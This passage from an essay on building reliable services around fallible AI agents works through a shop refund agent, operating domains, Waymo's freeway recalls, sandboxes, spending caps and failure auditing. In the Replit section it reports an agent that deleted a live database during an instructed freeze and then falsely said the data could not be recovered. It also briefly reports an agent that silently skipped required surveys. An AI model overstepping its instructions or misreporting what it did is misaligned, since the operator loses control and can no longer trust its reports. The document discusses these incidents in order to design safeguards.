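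If the shop removes the card field and code always returns the money to the original payment method, the agent cannot name another card, however persuasive the customer is and however often the model misreads the request. The shop can verify this by testing a short piece of code instead of sampling the model's behaviour. Khatri's written warning about the test suite cut the wasted runs by a third, whereas a harness that refused the command would have cut them to zero. When documentation falls short, Lopopolo's team turns the rule into code.

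The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to pay. An agent that has the new tool but can also log in to the old page can still send money anywhere. The runs in which agents passed over their MCP tools suggest that this could happen in practice. The tool also doesn't stop an agent from looking up the wrong order and making a valid call that refunds that order's original card. Similarly, OpenAI's linter blocks code that breaks the layering rules but passes code that follows them and does the wrong thing.

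Limiting the actions an agent can take also removes some useful ones. A customer who has closed the original card now needs a clerk, and the shop should count these cases against the errors it avoids. The code also becomes a shared cause of failure. A bug in the line that copies the card number affects every refund until someone notices, which can do more damage than a model that misreads one order in two hundred.

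### What a firm cannot rebuild

The shop owns its order system and can add tools to it, though even that may not be worth the money. OpenAI's team had no existing system to convert. Böckeler compares retrofitting an old codebase to running an automated code checker on it for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts.

The courier's tracking page and the marketplace where the shop also sells belong to other companies, and Marro and Torr explain why some of these companies will not help. A platform that keeps its users by making it hard to leave gains little from letting data out, and many terms of service forbid automated access. Marro and Torr expect agents to get around this by using the pages that people use, and agents seem increasingly able to do so, judging by their WebArena scores. But an agent on another company's page can press any button there, so greater skill makes errors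 rarer without making any of them impossible. Site owners can also add tests meant to keep software out, and Lù and colleagues point out that these tests get harder for people as agents improve.

The shop can put its own tool between the agent and the courier's page. A small program reads the page and returns one of three results: delivered, with a date; not delivered; or unknown. A blank or unfamiliar page counts as unknown, which the refund tool doesn't treat as proof either way. The courier may still redesign its site and break the program, but the shop would then see a sudden run of unknowns, which is easier to notice than scattered cases of the agent wrongly refusing refunds.

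Changing how customers behave is harder than changing a web page. The shop can replace the free-text email with a form that makes customers choose a reason from a list, which gives the agent clean, structured input. Floridi warned that enveloping can make people adjust to the machine because nothing else works. Robbins gives the extreme example of making a road safe for driverless cars by banning pedestrians and cyclists. The shop's form is milder, but it also loses information. A customer whose zip broke after two wears has to pick "faulty" or "changed my mind", and if they pick the wrong one, the agent never gets the explanation that a clerk would have read in the email.

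## Restricting where agents operate and what they can damage

A better refund tool doesn't help much if the agent misunderstands orders paid partly with a gift card. The shop can keep those orders away from the agent, and limit how much money or data it could lose if the agent makes a mistake on other orders. Makers of driverless cars face a similar problem, because a car that drives well on a dry street may drive badly on ice. They have developed a vocabulary for this problem that also works for software agents.

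### The operational design domain

The term "operational design domain" comes from J3016, a standard for describing automated driving by the engineering body SAE International. It means the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI fails to deliver?* gives the example of a slow driverless taxi that keeps to well-tested routes at certain hours. PAS 1883, a British specification, sorts the conditions into scenery (such as zones and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, uses the same three categories.

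In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins says that a developer who has written down a vehicle's operating conditions must also show that it drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Some cars can do this by handing control to a person in the driver's seat. A car with no driver has to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition by itself, usually by stopping somewhere safe.

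Nobody can be sure that a list of conditions is complete. Hawkins reviews several published checklists and notes that none is offered as a guarantee of completeness. Adding detail helps up to a point, but a very long list becomes unmanageable. He suggests starting with a coarse description and refining it where experience shows that a condition matters, such as low sun shining into a camera.

Restricting where a system operates is attractive because the system doesn't have to be good at everything. Fraunhofer IKS argues that even an unreliable AI component can serve well this way, and engineers can expand the permitted conditions as tests show that more of them are safe.

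### A domain for the refund agent

For a software agent, the conditions mostly cover which cases it takes, what it can do and when. The shop might set the following limits.

| Limit | At the refund desk | How the shop detects a breach | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case types | One item, sent in one parcel, paid for with one card | Code reads the order record | A clerk takes the case |
| Tools | Look up an order, refund an item, reply to the customer | The agent has no password for anything else, so the call fails | A clerk takes the case |
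| Spending | £50 per refund and £2,000 per day | The payment system keeps the totals | The payment waits for a manager |
| Customers | Accounts older than 30 days with fewer than three refunds this year | Code reads the account | A clerk takes the case |
| Hours | When a clerk is on duty and the courier's tracking works | Code checks the staff rota and sends the courier a test request every minute | The claim waits, and the customer gets a message saying so |

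Code detects every breach in the table, because the agent is a poor judge of whether it has left its domain. Fraunhofer IKS lists overconfidence and a failure to recognise unfamiliar inputs among the known weaknesses of neural networks. But code can't reliably check some useful conditions, because they appear only in the text of a message. For example, the shop may want a clerk to handle any customer who mentions an injury, but the order record has no field for injuries. A model or a person has to read the message, and either will sometimes miss the injury.

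A case can also leave the domain partway through. A customer returning a kettle may mention in her third message that the handle came off and she burned her hand. If the shop checks the conditions only when the request arrives, the agent will treat a safety complaint as an ordinary refund. The shop should check again just before issuing the refund, when stopping is still easy.

Stopping isn't always safe, though. Suppose the customer has asked for a refund instead of a replacement, and the agent has cancelled the replacement but not yet sent the money. If the case goes to a queue then, the customer has neither. The shop could put every check before the first change to the order, or have a program make both changes together. At night, when no clerk is on duty, the agent, like a driverless car, needs a fallback that works without anyone's help. A fallback that relies on staff also has to handle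 many cases at once, which Waymo's did not during the San Francisco blackout.

### What happens when the gate leaks

The gate is the check that decides whether a case is inside the domain. For example, the shop might receive 10,000 refund requests, of which 9,000 are inside the domain and 1,000 are outside. The agent fails on 0.2% of the inside cases and 20% of the outside ones, so if it handles everything, it fails on 18 inside cases and 200 outside ones, or 218 in all. A perfect gate would send the 1,000 outside cases to staff, leaving only the 18 failures inside the domain.

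Real gates are imperfect. The table shows what happens as more outside cases get through.

| Outside cases that get through | Agent's failures | Share of failures from outside cases | Failure rate on accepted cases | Cases for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0% | 0.20% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 10% | 0.22% | 990 |
| 1 in 10 | 38 | 53% | 0.42% | 900 |
| 1 in 4 | 68 | 74% | 0.74% | 750 |
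| All of them | 218 | 92% | 2.18% | 0 |

A gate that stops nine in ten outside cases removes most of the failures. The 100 outside cases it lets through are only about 1% of the 9,100 cases the agent accepts, but they cause 20 of the 38 remaining failures. Making the agent flawless on ordinary refunds would remove the other 18, so the shop would gain slightly more from fixing the gate than from perfecting the agent.

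The failure rate also depends on the mix of requests. If gift cards are popular in December and the share of outside cases doubles to 20%, the same agent behind the same gate fails 56 times in 10,000 requests instead of 38. A shop that checks only the software will not find the cause, because the software has not changed.

If a stricter gate wrongly turns away 5% of the inside cases, staff have 450 more ordinary refunds to process, and the agent avoids only about one failure. Staff also make mistakes. If they get 2% of the difficult cases wrong, even a perfect gate leaves 20 failures among the 1,000 cases they receive, in addition to the agent's 18.

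Machine-learning researchers study this trade-off as selective prediction, in which a system may decline to answer. They measure its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate on those cases. With no gate, the refund agent has 100% coverage and a risk of 2.18%. The perfect gate reduces these to 90% and 0.2%, and the gate that lets one outside case in ten through reduces them to 91% and 0.42%. A designer can usually lower the risk by having the system answer fewer cases, as long as it declines the ones it is more likely to get wrong.

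How many cases the agent should decline depends on costs. Suppose a clerk costs £4 per case and always gets it right, and a wrong refund costs the shop £100. Handing a case to the clerk saves money whenever the agent's chance of failure is above 4%, which is clearly true of the outside cases and not of the inside ones. Under these assumptions, 10,000 requests cost £21,800 in failures with no gate, £7,400 in failures and wages with the leaky gate, and £5,800 with the perfect one. If a wrong refund cost only £10, the threshold would be 40% and the agent should take every case.

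Selective prediction usually relies on a score the model produces for each case, whereas an operating domain relies on conditions people choose beforehand. The shop can test and explain a rule such as "no gift cards", but the rule will miss any problem its author didn't think of. A confidence score might catch some of those problems, at least in structured work like refunds, where the Princeton study found that recent models' confidence had become a better predictor of their failures. It makes sense to apply the rules first, then hand over the remaining cases in which the model is least confident.

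### Waymo's freeways

Waymo began offering the public driverless rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on California's highways, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). This greatly expanded where the cars operated, and within months they began having trouble in freeway construction zones.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes two sets of incidents in which its cars entered closed roads or lanes. Cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes that improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.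 According to the filing, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

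The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In early November, a Waymo car also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents. The order covers only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued,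 and Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo's recall covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. Its interim remedy was to keep them off freeways, and at the end of November it was still working on a final one. To return to freeways, Waymo has to satisfy the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

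### Events inside the boundary

A map can show that a freeway is inside the domain, but it may not show a temporary lane closure. A closure can appear overnight on a road that the car has driven safely a hundred times and be gone by morning. The cars in these incidents stayed inside the mapped area but met conditions they couldn't handle.

The only protection then is for the car to notice that conditions have changed, which is the second ability Hawkins says a developer must demonstrate. But a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone can't drive through it properly or tell that it should have stayed out, so the same weakness causes the failure and disables the gate. A refund agent has this problem if it overlooks an order's second parcel and also decides whether the order is a single-parcel case. A few lines of code that count the parcels don't share the agent's weakness.

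Better lists of conditions only partly help. A 2019 checklist that Hawkins describes already includes the freshness of a vehicle's road data and rare events such as police traffic stops. A developer who followed it would have considered closures and patrol cars, but the car would still need up-to-date information about each closure or the ability to recognise it from the cones.

Removing freeways from the domain prevents freeway incursions, but it also rules out all the freeway trips that would have gone well. It doesn't prevent similar events elsewhere. On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo issued another because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers notes that a software update had fixed this fault before the company filed the notice.

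Waymo had already used restrictions in place of a fix when it recalled cars over flooded roads in the spring. As an interim remedy, it tightened weather limits and updated the maps, and NHTSA records that every affected vehicle had these changes by 20 April. Flooded streets still stopped several cars in San Francisco in November. Limits based on weather have the same difficulty as limits based on place, because it is easy to forecast rain for a city but hard to predict which streets will flood.

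A boundary can also move while the cars are operating. Sierra Daily News reports that under new California rules, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports a two-minute limit for directing a fleet away. Similarly, the refund desk could have a switch that takes all of one courier's orders out of the domain when that courier's tracking system breaks. This works well for problems that somebody knows about and reports. It would not have helped with cones that nobody had told Waymo about, and it won't help the shop if the courier's system returns wrong dates without an error.

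### The crash record

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77), and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to people outside the car.

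An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. The study examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

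The size of the advantage depends on the city and the method, so a single percentage for Waymo's safety would be misleading. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports the institute's finding of 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90%. The two analyses cover different miles and count different crashes, and Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Both find the cars safer in all three cities.

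None of this shows whether the cars were safe on freeways. The human crash rates that Waymo uses exclude freeways, and the company says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Human drivers on city streets have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo would have to drive about 14 million freeway miles without a serious crash to show that its freeway rate was below that. It would probably need more, since freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets and the human rate to beat would be lower.

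The closed-lane incidents also don't appear in the crash statistics, because nobody was hit. A car travelling at speed past road workers is dangerous even when it misses them, and a regulator that relied on the crash record would not act until someone was hurt. So the DMV could reasonably restrict freeway driving while accepting that the same cars prevent many injuries on city streets. The shop should likewise be wary of judging its agent by an average, because an excellent record on single-item orders doesn't show how the agent would handle kinds of orders it has never been given.

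### Limits on damage

Some failures will get past any gate, so the shop also needs to limit the damage each one can do, in addition to keeping agents within an operating domain where they fail less often.

Read-only access, under which the agent investigates and a clerk pays, is the strictest of these limits. But an agent with read-only access can still do harm if it has any way to pass on what it reads. An agent that can open every order and write to customers could send one customer's address to another. The shop can reduce this risk by letting the agent open only the order the current customer is asking about.

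A sandbox is a separate copy of a system where the agent's actions have no effect outside. The agent can issue refunds through a dummy payment system, and a program can compare them with the correct ones before anything goes live. Sandboxes work less well for refunds than for programming, because a copy can't reproduce how a real customer will respond or what the courier's system will return when it malfunctions. The sandbox also has to be fully separate from the live payment system, because an agent that finds a working password for that system can spend real money.

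With a staged release, the shop gives a new version of the agent a small share of the work and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. This protects well against common faults but poorly against the rare faults in the reliability tail. Suppose the new version starts with 100 requests out of 10,000. If a fault ruins one refund in 20, it will almost certainly show up in the first 100, and the shop will have about 5 bad refunds to put right instead of 500. If the fault ruins one in 1,000, it has only about a 10% chance of showing up in the first 100.

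A spending cap limits the loss from a runaway agent, whatever caused the failure. If the shop normally refunds £1,200 a day, a daily cap of £2,000 leaves room for busy days. But a cap doesn't catch small, steady errors. An agent that overpays each of 40 daily refunds by £5 loses £200 a day, or £18,000 over 90 days, without reaching the cap. The cap must also cover all copies of the agent together, because ten copies with a £2,000 cap each can lose £20,000 in a day.

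### The Replit deletion

All these limits have to be built into the systems the agent uses, because the agent may not follow instructions. The best-known example is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The agent still deleted a live database, which by Lemkin's account held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

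The agent then told him that a rollback could not recover the data. Lemkin tried one, and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and worked on a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. Separating the databases is a much stronger protection than the freeze was, because it works even if the agent ignores instructions.

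A rollback was possible, although the agent had said it wasn't. Anyone who believed it might have started rebuilding the records by hand or overwritten the data the rollback needed. The shop should test its backups by restoring one before anything goes wrong, and it shouldn't rely on the agent to say what is recoverable.

### What undo cannot reach

Undo works on records that the shop controls. Many of an agent's actions have effects elsewhere.

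| The agent's action | What the shop can do | What it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a wrong note on an order | Restore the earlier version | Whatever a clerk did after reading the note |
| Deletes customer records | Restore last night's backup | The loss of today's changes, including correct ones by other people |
| Sends a customer a wrong promise | Send a correction | The customer has read the promise and may insist on it |
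| Pays £45 to the wrong person | Ask for the money back | The recipient may refuse or have spent it |
| Deletes the backups | Nothing, unless another copy exists | The loss of everything they held |

Backups need special care because recovering lost data depends on them. If the agent's password lets it delete both the database and its backups, one mistake can make the data unrecoverable. Keeping the backups under a separate account that the agent can't access prevents this.

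The shop can also make some actions reversible for a while by delaying them. If refunds go out at six each evening instead of immediately, the shop can cancel a wrong one before then. Customers wait a few hours longer, and the delay helps only if a person or program checks the refunds before they go out. The shop can delay emails in the same way, but not live chat replies, because those customers won't wait until evening.

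### When a restored agent acts twice

Restoring the agent itself causes a different problem, because it erases the agent's memory of recent actions without undoing their effects. Suppose the harness saves the agent's state at 10:00. The agent refunds a customer £45 at 10:01 and crashes at 10:02. When the harness restores the saved state, the agent has no record of the refund, so it correctly reasons from its memory that the refund is due and pays the customer again.

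Ordinary payment software guards against this by attaching an identifier, called an idempotency key, to each request. If the payment system receives two requests with the same key, it pays only once. A conventional program that restarts will usually send the same request with the same key. After the restore, an agent might instead word the reason differently, deduct the postage this time and refund £41, or make up a new key. The payment system then treats this as a new request and pays it.

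So code should create the key from facts that don't change, such as the order number and the item number, and the agent should not be able to alter the key. The shop also needs a log of completed actions that survives the restore, and the harness should give the agent this log before it continues. The agent can then see that it has already sent the refund and move on to telling the customer.

A restored agent may still repeat the mistake that made the restore necessary. Wang and colleagues judged this likely in most of the failed runs they traced. The harness therefore has to change something when it restores the agent, for instance by telling the agent why it failed.

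A fixed key for each item also has a drawback. Suppose the shop refunds half the price of a scratched lamp, and a week later the lamp stops working. The shop now owes the customer the other half, but the payment system rejects the second refund because it has the same key as the first, so a clerk has to send the rest.

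## Testing whether failures have been removed or hidden

With these restrictions and checks, the shop will log fewer failures. That may be because more customers are getting the right refund, or because the failures have moved somewhere the shop doesn't look. To find out, the shop has to follow cases to the end, including those the agent never took and those the customer abandoned.

### What can happen to a failure

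Suppose the agent, working alone, would have sent £45 to the wrong card. After the redesign, that failure can end in six ways.

| What happens | At the refund desk | Who benefits | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes impossible | Code copies the card from the order record | Customer and shop | The agent has no other way to pay |
| The agent never gets the case | A rule sends the order to a clerk | The customer | The clerk has the time and information to get it right |
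| A check stops it | A clerk rejects the payment before it goes out | The customer, after a delay | Somebody then sends the correct refund |
| Somebody reverses it | The shop cancels the payment that evening | Customer and shop | Nobody has acted on the mistake yet |
| Somebody else bears it | The customer spends an hour chasing the money | The shop, on paper | The shop doesn't count that hour |
| Nobody notices | The customer gives up | The shop, which keeps the money | Nobody looks |

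A reasonable standard is that a failure has been removed for a person if they get the right result about as quickly as before and without extra work. Making the wrong payment impossible meets this standard for everyone. Reversing a wrong payment often doesn't, because a customer whose £45 arrives three days late may already have paid an overdraft fee. If a customer has to chase the money or gives up, the failure no longer appears in the shop's records but still affects them.

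Refusing a case is harder to classify. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it can't support a conclusion and passes the case to a person. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI let them reach a person.

But a transfer only helps if someone answers and can solve the problem. From January 2027, Californians who ask for a human agent must get one within 15 minutes or have a conversation scheduled within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The shop could use a similar time limit to decide when a refusal counts as a handover, though a customer who reaches someone quickly can still get the wrong decision.

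How the shop classifies a failure also depends on whose work it counts. If a clerk catches a wrong payment, the customer is spared but the clerk has an extra task. That is a fair trade if the shop has hired enough clerks to handle the extra work. Otherwise, the shop has only moved the problem from its customers to its clerks.

### The argument that adaptation removes failures

Customers need the right refund, whichever part of the shop produces it. Engineers have long built dependable systems from parts that fail. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this for computing machines in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures from 1952 published in 1956. He treated error as an essential part of how a machine works, to be accounted for in its design.

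His simplest method gives the same input to three identical machines and accepts the majority's answer. If each machine errs independently with probability η, at least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. Three machines that are each wrong 5% of the time therefore give a wrong majority only 0.7% of the time. The part that counts the votes can fail too. If it does so with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

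ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the counter errs 1% of the time, the output is wrong 1.7% of the time. Adding more machines can't bring this below 1%, because a system is never more reliable than the last part to act. Repeating the procedure helps only if the counter's error rate is below one in six. Above that, the output's error rate drifts towards 50%.

To get past this floor, von Neumann replaced each wire with a large bundle and counted the signal as a "yes" only when at least 93% of the wires carried it. Assuming parts that fail once in 200 operations, he calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes could run for about eight hours between errors if every bundle had 14,000 wires. He judged this impractical with the components of his day, though he noted that a quarter more wires would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. MAKER, the system that solved the Towers of Hanoi by voting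 on every move, needed only about three votes per move, partly because it counted them with ordinary code, which practically never miscounts.

The argument is strong, but it assumes that errors are independent. Von Neumann adopted that assumption for simplicity and called dependent errors "a good deal more realistic". Suppose each of the three machines still errs 5% of the time, but all three share half of those errors. The majority is then wrong 2.7% of the time instead of 0.7%. Koopman, Kane and Black point out in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that copies of a system have identical software defects.

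The shop's safeguards are a rule, a payment program and a clerk. Because they work differently, they are less likely to share a weakness than three copies of one model. But all three rely on the same order record, so if the courier has recorded the wrong delivery date, they may all approve the same wrong refund.

Von Neumann could also assume that the right output was known. If the shop has coded its returns policy incorrectly, every safeguard will enforce the mistake, and redundancy will only make the service repeat it more consistently. So the argument shows that a reliable service is possible with an unreliable agent, but the shop still has to measure whether its own service is reliable.

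### The argument that adaptation hides failures

The agent is no better than before. It still fails on one in five cases outside its operating domain, and its record has improved because it is given fewer of them. Anyone who judges the agent by that record will overestimate its reliability, especially when deciding whether to give it new kinds of work.

The shop also can't list every kind of case that will cause trouble. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the resulting limit on progress the "heavy tail safety ceiling". In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its maker tests it for a billion miles and fixes every surprise that turns up.

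If there are 100 kinds of surprise, all equally common, each one turns up about ten times in testing and the maker can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs only once in 100 billion miles. The tests reveal about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeatedly driving such a car and fixing the failures that occur might never make it acceptably safe.

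The same arithmetic applies to refunds. With a gate that lets through one in ten outside cases, the agent fails 38 times in 10,000 requests, or about 380 times in 100,000. If those failures have 38 equally common causes, the shop sees each cause about ten times and can deal with all of them. If there are instead 38,000 equally common causes, it sees about 1% of them, and after 380 successful fixes the agent still fails 37.6 times in 10,000.

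A situation can be unexpected even when everything in it is familiar. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a stop sign's fixed pole with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose one. A car should stop and then go in the first case, but stay stopped in the second until the worker turns the sign around. He also warns that retraining on a known problem may not fix it, citing a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

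This argument is about how fast a developer can improve a system by fixing failures one at a time. The shop can still measure its overall failure rate, which is 38 in 10,000 whether the failures have 38 causes or 38,000. Some of the shop's protections also work against causes nobody has thought of. A £50 limit caps the loss from any single refund. A gate that lists what the agent may accept, rather than what it must refuse, sends unfamiliar types of order to a clerk. The gate doesn't catch unexpected failures in orders that look familiar, such as a wrong delivery date.

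Koopman himself recommends this kind of redesign. In his 2018 talk, an untrusted "doer" does the normal work, while safety depends entirely on a much simpler "checker" built to a higher standard. He also thinks driverless-car companies can reasonably use remote staff to handle rare situations, as long as the car requests help when it needs it and the person understands the situation and has enough time and control to resolve it. The person must also make few mistakes, because the car usually can't correct them.

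Koopman's argument therefore gives good reason to distrust a plan to fix the agent one failure at a time, but less reason to distrust a service that can refuse cases and limit damage. Its warning about selected cases still applies. The shop can truthfully report a low failure rate for the service under the conditions it has tested, but shouldn't present that rate as the agent's reliability.

### Counting the whole service

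The 38 failures are counted before any checks and exclude staff errors. Suppose a check catches 80% of them, leaving about 8. Staff handle the 900 cases that the gate refuses and get 2% of them wrong, which adds 18. The whole service then fails in about 26 of 10,000 cases, compared with 218 for an agent that handles every case unchecked.

That is a large improvement, but more than two-thirds of the remaining failures now come from the staff. A report on the agent alone would show 8 failures in 9,100 cases, or less than 0.1%, and would leave out the 18 from staff.

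The size of the improvement also depends on what the new service is compared with. Before the shop had an agent, its clerks handled everything. If they got 2% of the outside cases wrong and matched the agent's 0.2% on ordinary ones, they failed 38 times in 10,000. Compared with that, the new service prevents only about 12 failures, though it saves a great deal of labour.

Handling the 900 refused cases also costs £3,600 in labour, at £4 each. The check covers all 9,100 accepted cases to prevent about 30 failures. If a wrong refund costs £100 and a clerk has to redo each one the check stops, the check must cost less than about 32p per case to save money. A program can easily do it for less than that, but 32p is too little to pay for careful human review.

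Now suppose the share of outside cases triples to 30%, perhaps because the shop starts selling through a marketplace that splits its parcels. The gate refuses 2,700 cases, but the shop has planned for staff to handle about 1,000. The last column of the table assumes that staff also do the checking and that, under pressure, they make twice as many errors and catch half as many.

| Per 10,000 requests | 10% outside | 30% outside, staff keep up | 30% outside, staff overloaded |
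|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the agent accepts | 9,100 | 7,300 | 7,300 |
| Agent's failures before the check | 38 | 74 | 74 |
| Agent's failures after the check | 8 | 15 | 44 |
| Cases for staff | 900 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Staff failures | 18 | 54 | 108 |
| Total failures | 26 | 69 | 152 |

The staff may instead work at their usual pace and let the queue grow. The agent's failure rate after the check would then still look excellent, at about 0.2%, but 1,700 customers would be waiting for someone to read their claims.

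### What audits and reversals have measured

Few firms publish what happens to the cases their agents don't finish. One of the most detailed public audits is *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the US tax agency, the IRS. It examined an IRS chatbot that gives preprogrammed replies, without generative AI, and the live chats with staff that taxpayers can reach through it. The audit found problems in the records that could affect any AI agent that hands cases to people.

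When a live chat ended, the IRS employee chose one of three codes. The code "resolved or deflected" covered both taxpayers who got an answer and taxpayers sent to another part of the agency. The IRS also left out chats that people abandoned before reaching anyone. Including them lowers the share of chats counted as resolved in 2023 and 2024 from 58% to 46%. Neither figure is reliable, because the reports contained 22,628 more codes than chats, and one entry showed an employee handling 603 chats at once in a system that allowed three.

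IRS officials had credited the chatbots with reducing phone calls, but the agency had done no analysis that could support this. The chatbot asked two survey questions of people who hadn't moved on to a live chat, but officials told the auditors that they didn't collect or review the answers. When the auditors tested the chatbot themselves with 53 search terms, 44 produced an inadequate reply or weren't recognised.

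The IRS's phone surveys have a similar gap. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #3*, written by the office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, objects that end-of-call surveys miss people whose calls dropped or went to the wrong place. It suggests asking callers at the start whether they would answer a survey, so that the IRS can reach them even if the call fails. It also calls for measuring whether the IRS solved the taxpayer's problem, not just whether the taxpayer reached a person or a bot.

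Human staff don't always solve the problem either. In another audit, TIGTA listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS phone lines and judged that 52 of the callers, or 26%, received poor service, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 20% and 32%. A firm that counts every transfer to staff as a success would miss failures like these.

Companies that have brought staff back have published much less. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports. But according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The bank reversed the cuts in August. It admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations",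 according to the Cootamundra Herald, and confirmed to Information Age that the jobs had still been needed.

Both accounts of the calls may be true, since the bot could have handled 2,000 calls a week while demand grew by more than that. The union had an interest in the outcome, but overtime was the better measure because it reflects the work left for people. Neither account shows how often the bot gave wrong answers.

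Klarna, a payments company, also began hiring support staff again, as freelancers. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight in its decisions and that the result was "lower quality", according to TechInformed. His statement is an executive's judgement rather than an error rate. Klarna still planned to send customers to the AI first and let them ask for a person.

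Salesforce has added more fixed rules to Agentforce, its line of customer-service agents. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes a senior marketing executive as saying "we all had more confidence" in the models a year earlier. She blamed their randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. A spokesperson denied that the company was retreating, and Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports that Salesforce considers that interpretation too simple.

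The consultancy Cygnus Alpha describes a failure at one Agentforce customer, the home-security company Vivint. The agent had clear instructions to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but sometimes sent none and logged no error. The account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the failure also removed evidence, because Vivint would have had no survey responses from the customers the agent skipped.

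In these cases, companies either misjudged how much work their systems had taken over or chose to control those systems more tightly. The cases don't show how many failures the old or new arrangements produced. A company that wants to know this about its own service has to run the tests itself.

### How to run the test

Each of the following tests looks for failures in a different place.

| Test | What a good result shows | What a bad result shows |
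|---|---|---|
| Recheck a random sample of finished cases | Few failures have gone unnoticed | Customers are getting wrong results that the log doesn't contain |
| Run the agent in shadow on cases sent to staff | The agent has improved, or the gate is too strict | The agent is no better, and the service depends on the gate |
| Plant known errors | The checks catch errors of these kinds | More failures reach customers than the shop thought |
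| Change the data formats and the mix of cases | The service can cope with these changes | The good record depends on conditions that may not last |
| Count all human work and complaints | The shop has cut failures without creating more work | Failures have moved to staff or customers |
| Send every case to staff at once | The fallback can handle a surge | The service is reliable only on normal days |

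For the random sample, reviewers should work out the right refund from the original records before they see the agent's decision. Otherwise they may just accept it. The sample should also include cases that clerks decided, so that the shop learns how often the agent and the clerks each get refunds wrong. Reviewers should not be told who decided each case.

A small sample can miss rare failures. If 8 of the 9,100 accepted cases are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 has a 39% chance of containing none of them. By the rule of three, a clean sample of that size is still compatible with as many as about 27 failures among the 9,100. The shop can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily where failures are likely to go unreported, such as rejected claims and conversations the customer abandoned. It then has to weight the results, because those cases are a larger share of the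 sample than of the work.

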